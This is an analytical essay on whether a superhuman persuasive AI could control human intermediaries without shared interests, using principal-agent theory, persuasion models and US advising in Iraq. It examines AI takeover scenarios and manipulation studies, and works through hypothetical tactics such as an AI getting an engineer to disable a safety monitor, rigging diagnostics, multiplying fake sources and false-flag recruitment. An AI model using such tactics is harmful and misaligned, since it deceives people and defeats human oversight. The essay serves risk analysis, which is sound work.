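# Whether superhuman persuasion could replace shared interests in controlling human intermediaries

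## Why an AI working through people would face a problem of control

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. The agent has aims of their own and usually knows more about what they are doing than the principal can find out. Economists developed the theory to explain contracts. As the political scientist Stephen Biddle recounts in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (2017), others then applied it to elected officials and bureaucrats, to civil authorities and their armies, and to guerrillas and the states that back them. A newer application makes an AI the principal. An AI that pursued a goal through hired workers, advisers or officials would depend on people who might idle, cheat, inform on it or take a better offer.

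One way to avoid this problem is to rely on people with shared interests, meaning people who have their own reasons for wanting the outcome. Some writers on AI risk think that a sufficiently persuasive AI wouldn't need shared interests, because it could talk people into loyalty. Persuasion here means any change in what someone believes, wants or does that is brought about by communication. It includes manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness. Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the best humans, which is well short of being able to make anyone do anything. "Intermediary" is a safer word than "agent" for the person in the middle, because "agent" now also means an AI system that acts on its own.

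### Why an AI might need people

AI systems run on servers and cannot do physical jobs such as collecting a parcel. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them hire people for this work. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists early jobs such as picking up a registered package from a post office, reviewing a restaurant and holding up a sign in a crowded place. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. A longer trial is under way in San Francisco, where the startup Andon Labs has put an AI called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge of a shop. The project grew out of a vending machine that Andon Labs had installed at Anthropic's headquarters about a year before (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed about twenty applicants by video call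 with the camera off, but the shop still needs a person for physical tasks such as unlocking the door.

The law is a second obstacle. Andon Labs, rather than Luna, signed the shop's lease and employs its staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Several American states have moved to keep AI systems from doing either themselves. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, and defines personhood as the rights and obligations a person has under state law. Idaho and North Dakota had already passed similar laws, in 2022 and 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts related bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which passed.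 Ohio's bill was more specific. As introduced, it would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

An AI with plans of its own would therefore want a person to hold the bank account and sign for the building. It might not always need one. Robots could take over the physical work, and *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, acknowledges in a footnote that powerful AIs may largely remove a plotter's need for human allies. The AI would face the control problem only while it still needed people, however long that was.

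### What makes an intermediary obey

Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, separates hidden actions, which the principal does not fully observe, from hidden information, which the intermediary knows and the principal does not. A courier who reports that an office was closed without having gone there is an example of hidden action. An official who nods along in a meeting but has already decided to go to the police has hidden information. Biddle calls the damage agency loss, the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

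One inequality is enough to keep track of an intermediary's reasons. They obey when

**w + s + m ≥ b + c**

Here w is the pay for obeying, s is the value the intermediary personally places on the outcome, m is the penalty they expect for disobeying, b is what they would gain by deviating, and c is the burden of obeying in effort, risk or conscience. Obeying gives them w + s − c and deviating gives them b − m, so obeying is at least as good when w + s − c ≥ b − m, which rearranges to w + s + m ≥ b + c. Carroll's model separately requires that the intermediary prefer the requested action to every other available action and prefer the whole arrangement to walking away. The inequality covers both conditions if walking away counts as a way to deviate.

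For an intermediary with w = 4, s = 1, m = 2, b = 6 and c = 3, the left side is 7 and the right side is 9, so they disobey. The principal can make up the difference of 2 with more pay (w = 6), a heavier expected penalty (m = 4), or an intermediary who cares more about the result (s = 3). These changes are interchangeable in the arithmetic but very different to depend on in practice.

Pay counts toward w only if it depends on obedience, which the literature calls conditionality. The staff of Luna's shop receive guaranteed pay, so their wages give them no reason to arrive on time on a given morning. Fear of losing the job might, but that belongs in m. Conditional pay also has to be believable. Biddle points out that the principal promises both to pay if the work gets done and to withhold payment if it does not, and that each promise undercuts the other. People doubt that a patron who loudly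 threatens to leave will pay them, but are tempted to slack off if its support is unshakable. Commercial contracts reduce this problem because courts enforce them. An AI that the law does not recognise could not go to court in its own name, and would have to rely on the legal standing of a company or a human owner.

Monitoring works through m, which is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, so a one-in-five chance of losing 10 gives the 2 in the example. Monitoring costs money, and Biddle notes that the more a principal spends on it, the less it saves by delegating. An AI may have an advantage here, since it can watch many cameras and read many messages cheaply. But watching raises m only if misconduct is then penalized. Luna oversaw its shop through security cameras and wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of the policy while one worker came late to 17 of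 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes a company statement saying it believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that in July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna, by then running on a newer model, logged "no issue". This is only one shop, and better software may well stop an AI from forgetting its policies.

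Shared interests, the s in the inequality, differ from the other remedies because they are present whether or not anyone is watching, and the principal does not have to keep maintaining them. Biddle expects agency loss to grow in proportion to the gap between the two sides' interests. He also thinks interests are the hardest part to change, since a government can add inspectors and stricter conditions to a programme more easily than it can make a partner want the same thing.

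Contract theory offers one way to create something close to a shared interest. In what Carroll calls selling the firm to the agent, the intermediary pays a fixed sum and then owns whatever the work produces, so they benefit directly from doing it well. This fails when the intermediary cannot afford the price or dislikes the risk. It also requires an output that a person can own and enjoy, and few of the things a scheming AI might want from an official are like that. A principal can also search for people who already care. The Newcastle University review *Agency Theory* describes employers who pay below the market rate during an apprenticeship and raise wages afterwards, which deters applicants with little commitment. An AI in conversation with millions of people could search very widely, but it would then be using shared interests rather than replacing them.

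### The claim and its premises

Holden Karnofsky gives a well-known version of the worry in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky imagines a large population of AIs, no cleverer than skilled humans, that coordinate against humanity and need property safe from shutdown. They recruit human allies, give them valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy land. Because the site would officially belong to humans, the authorities could find it hard to detect. The AIs recruit these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and genuine promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Threats are penalties and promises are deferred rewards, both ordinary ways of controlling intermediaries, so the argument does not require persuasion alone to secure the allies' cooperation.

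The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further, proposing that an AI could pick a portfolio of human proxies, help them rise to power as Lenin or Bonaparte did, and back whichever ones make progress. It argues that willing people would be plentiful "even ignoring monetary incentives", because some chatbot users have already wrecked their lives over delusions about the chatbots. It concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects better models to reach more ordinary people. Commenters were less sure. One suggested that evolution has tuned humans for persuasion far more than for mathematics, which would make persuasion a harder skill to surpass. Another observed that Charles Manson held followers with drugs and power games as well as words.

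Other sources treat persuasion as one factor among several. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists it with weapons design, strategic planning and cyber offence among the capabilities that could help a small group seize power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes the researcher Richard Ngo on AI assistants that emotionally manipulate their users and make more and more of their decisions for them, until the assistants in effect control large organisations. The same page includes the counterargument that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and this does not generally disempower them.

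For persuasion to replace shared interests, several things have to be true together:

1. AI systems will persuade better than the best humans do.
2. The advantage extends from opinions and cheap gestures to acts that cost the person something.
3. The effect lasts, or the AI can renew it as often as it needs to.
4. It survives rival influence, and survives the person's or other people's discovery of what is going on.
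5. It works on enough people, and on the right ones.

Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole chain about 33 percent. The premises are not really independent, since a persuader good enough to get people to risk prison would probably also be good at answering a worried spouse. The fifth premise also depends on the plan. It is much harder to meet if the plan needs a nation's civil service than if it needs one chief executive, and the forum author regards the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. Evidence for the first premise, which attracts most of the excitement, does not settle any of the other four.

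### Testing for loyalty

To replace shared interests, persuasion would have to produce equally reliable loyalty. The intermediary would have to obey even when obedience requires sacrifice, when nobody is watching, and when a rival offers more. Suppose the AI has persuaded the intermediary in the example to care a little more, so that s rises from 1 to 3 and they now obey by the narrowest margin. The table shows what that person would do under each of these strains.

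| Situation | Reasons to obey | Reasons to deviate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Obeys, just |
| Costly: c rises to 6 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Disobeys |
| Unobserved: no penalty, and the pay comes either way | 3 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Disobeys |
| Contested: a rival raises b to 10 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 10 + 3 = 13 | Disobeys |
| All of these at once | 3 | 10 + 6 = 16 | Disobeys |

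To keep this person cooperating through the last row by persuasion alone, the AI would have to raise s from 1 to 16. The figures are invented, and different ones would give a different multiple. But a shift in attitude that is more than enough on an ordinary day, when wages and supervision provide most of the reason to cooperate, can be far too small on a critical one. Experiments that measure persuasion on ordinary days will therefore tend to overstate how well it can replace loyalty.

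How much control an AI needs depends on whom it is using, and for errands it may need none. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings on RentAHuman about two weeks after the site opened. Of these, 99 had come through software channels rather than the ordinary web page, though people can use those channels too. The median price was $25 per worker, the listings had drawn 50,953 applications, and workers had no reliable way to tell whether a human or a machine was hiring them. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and payment through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the job is done. Escrow lets an AI without legal standing make a believable promise to pay once the job is done, which it could not otherwise do.

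Requesters often ask workers for proof. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) audited 779 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman. Almost half called for action in the physical world, 37.1 percent required a photograph, 30.9 percent proof of identity, and 19.4 percent repeated checks. Listings under an agent or bot label required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks more often than those under a human label (75.0 against 55.3 percent), but the agent and bot listings came from only twenty display names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis. The audit doesn't show whether workers complied, and more than half of the listings had already been cancelled. Still, if a requester can tell from a photograph whether a worker put up a sign, the worker's opinion of the AI hardly matters.

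Officials are another kind of intermediary, valuable for the discretion they exercise over months or years. Nobody can specify in advance every decision a regulator or a security chief should make, and CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* explains that a contract cannot cover what a court cannot verify. Paying by results does not solve the problem either. In Biddle's example, a partner army loses a battle, and the principal cannot tell whether its officers shirked or had bad luck. Officials also have other principals, such as superiors, voters and foreign governments, and can play one off against another. Human patrons have often faced these problems, with mostly discouraging results.

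The AI Futures Project scenario depends on officials of this kind. A government committee oversees the most advanced AI, which is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Some members consider seizing more power for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. They keep pursuing their own interests without becoming loyal to the AI, and falsely believe that they share control. One of the story's starting assumptions is that nobody can confidently check the AI's goals. A member who found out the truth would have a self-interested reason to act against the AI.

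## How persuasion could change what an intermediary does

The AI in the AI Futures Project story changes only what the committee members believe. Talk could also change what a person wants or how they see themselves, make them attached to the persuader, or mislead them about whom they are serving. Economists tend to define persuasion more narrowly. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence behaviour (incentives, making the act easier, and supplying information) and counts only the last as persuasion. An AI would have no reason to limit itself to supplying information. The four routes act on different parts of the inequality w + s + m ≥ b + c, and they fail in different ways.

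### Changing beliefs about consequences

People respond to the pay, penalties and temptations they expect, and their expectations can be wrong. The intermediary in the running example is 2 points short of obeying. If the AI convinced them that the rival offering 6 would pay only 4, they would obey without caring more about the outcome. Convincing them that the job is less risky would lower c and could have the same effect.

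*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how often this can succeed against a very capable listener. The listener is Bayesian, meaning they revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and they know how the persuader decides what to reveal. In the main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30 percent and will convict if it reaches at least 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly.

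Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty, and if an investigation revealed everything, the judge would convict only those 30. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less precise investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict each of them. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent.

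No investigation can do better than 60 percent. The judge's beliefs, averaged over all the results the investigation might give, have to equal the belief the judge started with. Call the starting belief p, the threshold for acting t, and the chance of winning assent P. The cases where the judge convicts contribute at least P × t to an average that is only p. So, whenever p is below t,

**P ≤ p / t**

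The threshold rises with how much a person would lose by acting wrongly, compared with what they would gain by acting rightly. If the loss would equal the gain, they need to be 50 percent sure. If it would be nine times as large, they need to be 90 percent sure. Suppose an AI wants an engineer to switch off a safety monitor because it is supposedly faulty, and the engineer at first thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is. If a mistake would do the engineer little harm, so that the threshold is 50 percent, the AI can succeed at most 60 percent of the time (0.3 / 0.5). If a mistake would end the engineer's career and the threshold is 90 percent, the maximum falls to about 33 percent (0.3 / 0.9).

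The formula has no term for eloquence, so a superhuman persuader would convince this listener at most 33 percent of the time, the same as any competent persuader. It could look for an engineer who already distrusts the monitor (a starting belief of 80 percent would give 89 percent), or make the act less dangerous. Any agreement it won would also be fragile. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under the prosecutor's best strategy the judge is exactly indifferent when convicting, because making the judge more certain would use up evidence that could have helped to convict someone else. A persuader that maximises how often people say yes therefore leaves those people barely convinced, and one piece of contrary news could change their minds.

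Lying does not raise the ceiling on what a persuader can achieve if the listener knows how the persuader operates. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other rules of communication would give the persuader more, even rules that allow any statement, since a listener who expects lies discounts them. The ceiling no longer applies when the listener is wrong about how the persuader operates. If the engineer believes that a diagnostic tool reports only real faults, and the AI has set it to report a fault every time, the engineer will switch off the monitor every time. Seven in ten of the reports will be false, so this works only until somebody checks.

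In the forum thread *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggests using the model to think about persuasive AI, and one reply objects that it assumes a truthful expert. The result about lying answers much of this objection. Another reply, which is harder to answer, points out that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update rationally.

Real people don't always update their beliefs rationally. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) studies listeners who under-react, moving only part of the way to the belief that the evidence supports. Suppose the engineer moves halfway each time. Conclusive proof of a fault would lift them from 30 percent only to 65, short of the 90 they need, but a second round would bring them to 82.5 and a third to about 91. Repetition therefore works on this engineer, though it would be useless on a rational listener. The persuader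 can also try again after a failed attempt, because a listener who under-reacts never rules anything out completely. Still, Azrieli and Das show that the persuader's power over these listeners stays limited however long the sequence of messages.

Another error is giving too little weight to prior beliefs. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that if a judge makes this error, a prosecutor gains by spreading the case over time, because even a message with no information moves the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt toward 50 percent. With a moderate bias, one such message raises a belief of 30 percent to about 40 percent. The drift stops at 50 percent, so it helps a lot with easy requests but much less with dangerous ones, which require more confidence.

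The worst case comes from listeners who mistake one source for many. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, models a person who treats every message as independent when a single sender has coordinated them all. With enough messages, the sender can lead this person to almost any belief, true or false. In the engineer's case, one copy of a weak report would justify raising the belief only from 30 to about 37 percent, but an engineer who takes ten copies for ten separate findings reaches 90 percent. The highest chance of assent the sender can achieve then rises from 33 percent to about 82 percent. An AI that ran ten accounts, or advised ten of the engineer's colleagues, would be well placed to try this. Levy and colleagues call this a worst-case scenario, since the listener suspects no coordination and the sender can use as many messages as it likes.

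To exploit any of these errors, the persuader has to know which one the listener makes. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) notes that a sender who does not know how biased the listener is cannot precisely target the point at which the listener changes their mind. A sender that mistook an under-reacting listener for a rational one would offer just enough evidence to bring a rational listener to 50 percent, which would leave the actual listener below it.

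A persuader can also offer a new explanation of the facts without changing them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) find in *Using Models to Persuade* that people prefer explanations that fit what they have seen, but the better an explanation fits, the less it moves their beliefs. In their model, persuaders also have an advantage if they can send each listener a private, tailored message, which an AI can do at almost no cost. Tailoring is risky, though, if the listeners tell each other what they heard.

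In all of these cases, the intermediary still acts out of self-interest. They obey because they expect to benefit, and they can find out whether they were right.

### Changing wants or identity

New cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, spend their first day having their heads shaved, putting on uniform and repeating a salute until they get it exactly right. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, use the academy to illustrate a motive that standard economics leaves out. The Army wants people who would feel bad about themselves if they fell short as officers, and it spends four years producing them. In the model a worker's satisfaction is

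**U = ln y − e + I − t × |e\* − e|**

where y is income, e is effort, I is what the worker gets from belonging to a social category, e\* is the effort that people in that category think proper, and t is how much it hurts to fall short of it (or to exceed it). Insiders, who identify with the organisation, think they should work hard. Outsiders think they should do as little as possible.

Suppose that hard work costs 1 more than slacking, and that t is 0.4. Insiders who slack save the 1 but lose 0.4 in self-respect, so a reward of 0.6 is enough to keep them working hard. Outsiders lose 0.4 in self-respect by working hard, so they need 1.4. If t were 1 or more, insiders would need no reward for effort. Insiders also enjoy belonging, so they accept lower pay overall. Less of their pay has to depend on results, which saves the organisation more money because people who dislike risk demand higher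 pay when it varies.

This is the closest formal case of persuasion replacing interests. In the running example, an AI that raised s from 1 to 4 would turn 7 into 10, above the 9 on the other side. It could then cut the wage from 4 to 3 and the intermediary would still obey. However, s is the value a person places on the outcome, whereas Akerlof and Kranton's insider cares about living up to an ideal of conduct. The arithmetic is the same, and the difference may even help a principal, since someone who cares about being a good officer may carry out orders they think pointless.

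Akerlof and Kranton expect organisations to rely on identity when effort is hard to observe, when effort matters most in a crisis, and when instilling the identity takes few resources. An AI working through officials would often meet the first two conditions, but perhaps not the third. The Army gets volunteers who are open to its methods, isolates them from civilians, and makes it hard to quit. An AI that can only talk to officials lacks most of these tools. But people form group loyalties easily. Akerlof and Kranton cite experiments in which people favoured their own group even when they knew they had been assigned to it at random, and a camp in Oklahoma where two cabins of boys were fighting a week after they arrived. They also point to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their view of themselves. People who have chosen something unpleasant can change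 that view to make sense of the choice. An AI might exploit this by asking for small favours before large ones.

The evidence that employers can pay less when workers identify with the organisation is suggestive. A 1955 comparison that Akerlof and Kranton quote found that civilian executives earned five times as much as Air Force brigadier generals of seemingly similar rank, even though the generals had more people under them. In a 1991 American survey, 78 percent of employees said their values were similar to those of their organisation. But Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge that they cannot tell from the survey whether firms had changed their workers or workers had picked firms they already agreed with. Selecting people who already agree is the old way to get shared interests, so the survey is weak evidence that anyone can create them.

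People also tend to identify with those near them. Akerlof and Kranton quote a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that fear of looking weak in front of comrades could control a man as strongly as fear of the guardhouse. Civilian workgroups also have norms, which can keep effort below what the employer wants. Strict supervision makes this worse, because workers come to see the supervisor as the enemy and stop identifying with the employer. One steelworker, Mike, sometimes dented the steel to see if the damaged piece would get through.

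This complicates the inequality, which adds its terms as if they were independent. Suppose the AI pays to install cameras to monitor an intermediary whose s it has raised to 4. The cameras raise m from 2 to 4, but the intermediary resents them and s falls back to 1, so the total drops from 10 to 9.

### Creating attachment to the persuader

A person may do things for someone they love or admire that they would not do for the cause itself. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how this could happen with a chatbot. Over a long series of one-to-one conversations, the person grows familiar with the chatbot and confides in it more, and it can then use their trust to get something. In a trivial case, a user asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner, and it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. In a more serious one, the partner chats with the user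 after a political debate and steers them toward doubting one of the candidates. Unlike a celebrity who endorses a product to everyone with the same message, a virtual partner can tailor what it says to each user.

Attachment raises two terms in the inequality. The person wants to please the persuader, which adds to s, and dreads losing it, which adds to m. If s rose from 1 to 3 and m from 2 to 3, the total would again be 10. But the person values the relationship, and cares about the AI's goal only because it is the AI's. The persuader therefore has to stay in touch and remain lovable, and a software update that changed its personality might undo months of work.

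A devoted follower can also act in ways the persuader doesn't want. Burtell and Woodside describe how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and went public after a supervisor dismissed the idea. Google had never intended LaMDA to convince anyone of this. If an AI had a plan to hide, a follower who talked to the press on its behalf would make the plan harder to conceal.

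### Misleading people about whom they serve

In a false-flag recruitment, the recruiter pretends to represent someone the target would be glad to help. A spy service might approach an official in the name of a country the official admires, knowing he or she would refuse to work for the service itself. An AI could pose as a campaign group, a regulator or the intermediary's own employer.

This route needs a cover story and leaves the person's values as they are. For example, a campaigner might place a value of 4 on stopping a pipeline. If a request to leak a survey seems to come from fellow campaigners, all 4 points count toward obeying it, whatever the AI wants the survey for. The AI benefits from a strong interest that it neither created nor shares. The ceiling of p / t does not apply here, because it holds only for listeners who know whose interests the persuader serves.

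The experiment closest to false-flag recruitment tested only the effect of hidden aims. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people talked through imaginary decisions with an AI assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and some of the assistants had secret instructions to push a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8 percent with a neutral one. The gap was also large for financial decisions, although the paper gives two sets of figures (62.3 against 35.8 percent in the abstract, 61.4 against 28.3 percent in the results).

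In the emotional dilemmas, 86.4 percent of people found the manipulative assistant helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral one. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics did not make people switch more often, but it did make them more suspicious in the financial scenarios, where 28.9 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent when the assistant had only its hidden aim. Sabour and colleagues provide fair evidence that people will follow an adviser whose loyalties they have misjudged. But the choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the participants, and nobody had to keep a secret or carry on for a month.

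The cover story limits what an AI can ask for. The campaigner will leak a survey but will not hand over the campaign's membership list, and the more unusual the request, the more likely they are to call a colleague and check. If they learn the truth, s drops from 4 to a value that reflects their view of the AI's real purpose, and c rises because they are ashamed or angry. If s returns to 1, obeying scores 7 points and refusing scores at least 9.

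### What each kind of change depends on

In *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), the psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three processes behind such changes. He later traced the idea, in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), to cases such as religious conversion and "brainwashing", which went deeper than outward conformity but left beliefs that still needed outside support.

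| Process | Why the person goes along | When they act on it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or avoid punishment | When the persuader can observe them | A change in the rewards and penalties |
| Identification | To keep a relationship that helps define who they are | When the relationship is on their mind | The relationship stops satisfying them |
| Internalisation | Because the act fits their own values | Whenever those values bear on the matter | They see a better way to serve those values |

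Kelman tested this on Black college freshmen, who each heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The recordings presented the speaker as having power over rewards, as attractive, as a credible expert, or as none of these. The students filled in three questionnaires: one when the speaker would see their answers, one when they only had the speaker in mind, and one when neither was true. The powerful speaker influenced answers only when the speaker would see them, the attractive speaker only when the students had the speaker in mind, and the expert in all three cases. These results fit the theory closely, but they concern opinions about a single recording, and nobody had to act on those opinions.

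Changing what someone believes about pay and penalties produces compliance, which doesn't help an AI that cannot watch them. A credible argument that an act serves the person's own values can produce internalisation, and attachment produces identification. A new identity usually starts as one of these kinds of change and may develop into another. The wartime recruits, for example, at first feared their comrades' ridicule but eventually held themselves to the same standard. A false flag appeals to values that the person internalised long ago, so it works without observation or affection for as long as the person believes the cover story.

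An earlier experiment by Kelman suggests that the routes can interfere with one another. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions, and then wrote essays. Those given firm instructions and guaranteed an attractive reward for agreeing expressed the most agreement in their essays, but their opinions changed less than those of pupils who were freer to choose. If adults are similar, an AI that paid well for loyalty would get more immediate obedience but less conviction. Raising w would hold back s, much as the cameras did.

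An AI that needed people to act alone and make sacrifices would want internalisation. But Kelman also found that internalised behaviour is more idiosyncratic and flexible, because it becomes part of everything else the person values. A persuader can therefore convince someone of an idea and still have little control over what they do with it. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism and whose readers responded by demanding safer food.

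### Whether induced interests are shared interests

If West Point succeeds in giving cadets the Army's goals, it is hard to say why those goals are not the cadets' own. Everyone's interests come from somewhere. Akerlof and Kranton note that parents, teachers and priests all teach norms, which people then make their own. Few people would say that a doctor's concern for patients is not the doctor's own just because a medical school encouraged it. On this view, persuasion could never replace shared interests, because persuasion that worked well enough would create them. That would do little to reassure people worried about AI, since an AI that could create allies would no longer have to find people who already agreed with it.

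The opposite view is that an interest counts as shared only if it exists without the principal's effort, and that this makes a practical difference. Suppose a farmer wants a dam because it would irrigate her land, and her neighbour wants it because an AI talked him into it. On the day of the vote both have an s of 4 and do as the AI hopes. Over the next year, every dry week reminds the farmer why the dam matters, but the neighbour has no such reminder unless the AI provides one. Obedience in the running example takes an s of at least 3, so the neighbour can lose only one of the three points that persuasion added and still obey.

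Events also affect the farmer and the neighbour differently. If the cost of the dam doubles, the farmer can work out whether the water is still worth it, while the neighbour may need the AI to explain why the news does not matter, and a rival may reach them first. If both learn that an AI has been behind the campaign, the farmer still needs water, but the neighbour has a reason to wonder why they ever cared. The farmer could also lose interest in the dam by selling the land or digging a well, and the AI could do nothing about that except start persuading them. If the neighbour loses interest, the AI can at least renew the interest it created.

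Knowing about the influence isn't always enough to undo it. West Point's cadets can see how the Army is influencing them, and the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example convicts despite knowing the prosecutor's motives. The neighbour's support is most at risk if it is based on something false, such as a forecast the AI made up.

So the answer depends on which of Kelman's processes has occurred. An internalised interest that rests on no falsehood would pass the same tests as the farmer's, so it should count as shared. The AI would then have a willing ally who, like any other, could refuse an order that doesn't serve the cause. Compliance and identification give the AI more control over the intermediary, but it has to maintain the rewards or the relationship, which are substitutes for a shared interest.

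An AI could try to avoid this choice by getting people to internalise obedience itself, as armies try to do. Akerlof and Kranton quote an Air Force guide that tells officers that to lose faith in the system "is to place self before service". The armies' approach seems to work on many people. But armies use years of training and the constant company of others who believe the same thing, and they still keep harsh punishments for the people it fails on.

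## What happened when human patrons relied on persuasion

The US Army has found foreign officers much harder to shape than its own cadets. Between 2003 and 2011, the United States spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's new security forces and sent tens of thousands of people to train and advise them. In June 2014, the Iraqi Army's Second Division collapsed, and a few hundred Islamic State fighters in pickup trucks took Mosul. In *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2022/23), the political scientist Rachel Tecott Metz partly blames the advisers' reliance on friendship and argument to influence Iraqi leaders, who routinely ignored their advice.

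Writers on this subject use "patron" for a state that arms and advises a weaker government, and "client" for that government. Like the officials an AI might depend on, a client has wide discretion and aims of its own, and no court will enforce its agreement with the patron.

### The ladder of influence

Metz describes influence over a client as a ladder with four rungs, which are teaching, persuasion, conditionality and direct command. An Iraqi commander, for example, might list "ghost soldiers", men who do not exist or never turn up, and keep their pay. An adviser who teaches assumes the commander lacks only knowledge and shows him how to keep an accurate roll. An adviser who persuades might set an example, befriend him, give him something in the hope that he will feel obliged, or argue that an honest roll would help him win battles. An adviser who uses conditionality tells him that his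 supplies will stop until he corrects the roll. Under direct command, an American officer takes over the unit and corrects the roll. Advisers can combine these methods, so the question is whether they added conditions after persuasion failed.

Metz found that from 2004 to 2011, in every province of Iraq, the US advisers inside Iraqi units relied almost entirely on teaching and persuasion. The study drew on more than a hundred interviews with US advisers and retired Iraqi generals, 317 oral histories from advisers who had served in Iraqi units, and newly declassified documents from US Central Command. Written records often mention "pressure" without explaining what it consisted of, so Metz asked the people involved, and travelled to Jordan and Iraq to hear the Iraqi side.

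Their commanders also relied on persuasion. General George Casey, who led the coalition forces from 2004 to 2006, wanted Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki to let competent Sunni officers serve and to stop giving orders directly to army units. The two met three times a week. Casey argued that insurgents were a greater danger to al-Maliki than a return of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party, and that only a professional army could deal with them. He also tried to make Iraqi leaders think his suggestions were their own ideas. When US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked for stronger pressure, Casey refused on the grounds that an adviser should defer to al-Maliki's decisions. Casey has since publicly acknowledged that he could not convince al-Maliki.

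General David Petraeus was the main exception. While running the training command, he learned that Ayad Allawi, the interim prime minister, wanted personal control of an elite counter-terrorism force. Petraeus said that the United States would stop funding the force if that happened, and Allawi gave up the idea. In 2007 and 2008, when he commanded all coalition forces, Petraeus refused to provide resources for rebuilding police commando brigades until the government dismissed commanders he considered corrupt or incompetent, and it dismissed many of the worst. The next two generals in the post went back to persuasion and had as little success as Casey.

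Casey and Petraeus made different kinds of requests, which may explain some of the difference in their results. Petraeus mostly asked for things that a leader could settle with one decision and that anyone could check, while Casey wanted al-Maliki to govern differently for years.

### Why the clients refused

Most of the Iraqis who ignored the advice understood it. "No one in the new Iraqi Army actually wanted a strong Iraqi Army," a retired Iraqi general told Metz. This attitude can be rational. Biddle explains that in states where armed factions share power, the army may be more dangerous to the ruler than any foreign enemy. Rulers protect themselves by buying off officers, by involving them in crimes so that they would fall with the regime, and by keeping the army weak through overlapping chains of command and the promotion of loyalists. These measures produce bad soldiers. The Americans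 were asking al-Maliki to give up these protections and rely on officers trained by a foreign power. Biddle thinks he would probably have seen such officers as a Trojan horse. Lower down, commanders pocketed the pay of ghost soldiers and steered contracts to their relatives.

Biddle and Metz disagree about how much the patron knew. Biddle expects small advisory teams to miss a lot, because a government can let American money cover its military costs and quietly spend its own on political allies. Metz thinks lack of information was rarely if ever the obstacle. Advisers saw and reported the corruption and the sectarian promotions, and senior Iraqis often defended these practices instead of hiding them. Clients did tell advisers what they wanted to hear, but most advisers were "frustrated, not fooled". Both accounts may be right, since an empty barracks is easier to notice than a diverted budget.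 But Casey spent years complaining about things everyone could see. As in Luna's shop, closer monitoring would have changed little unless someone acted on the findings.

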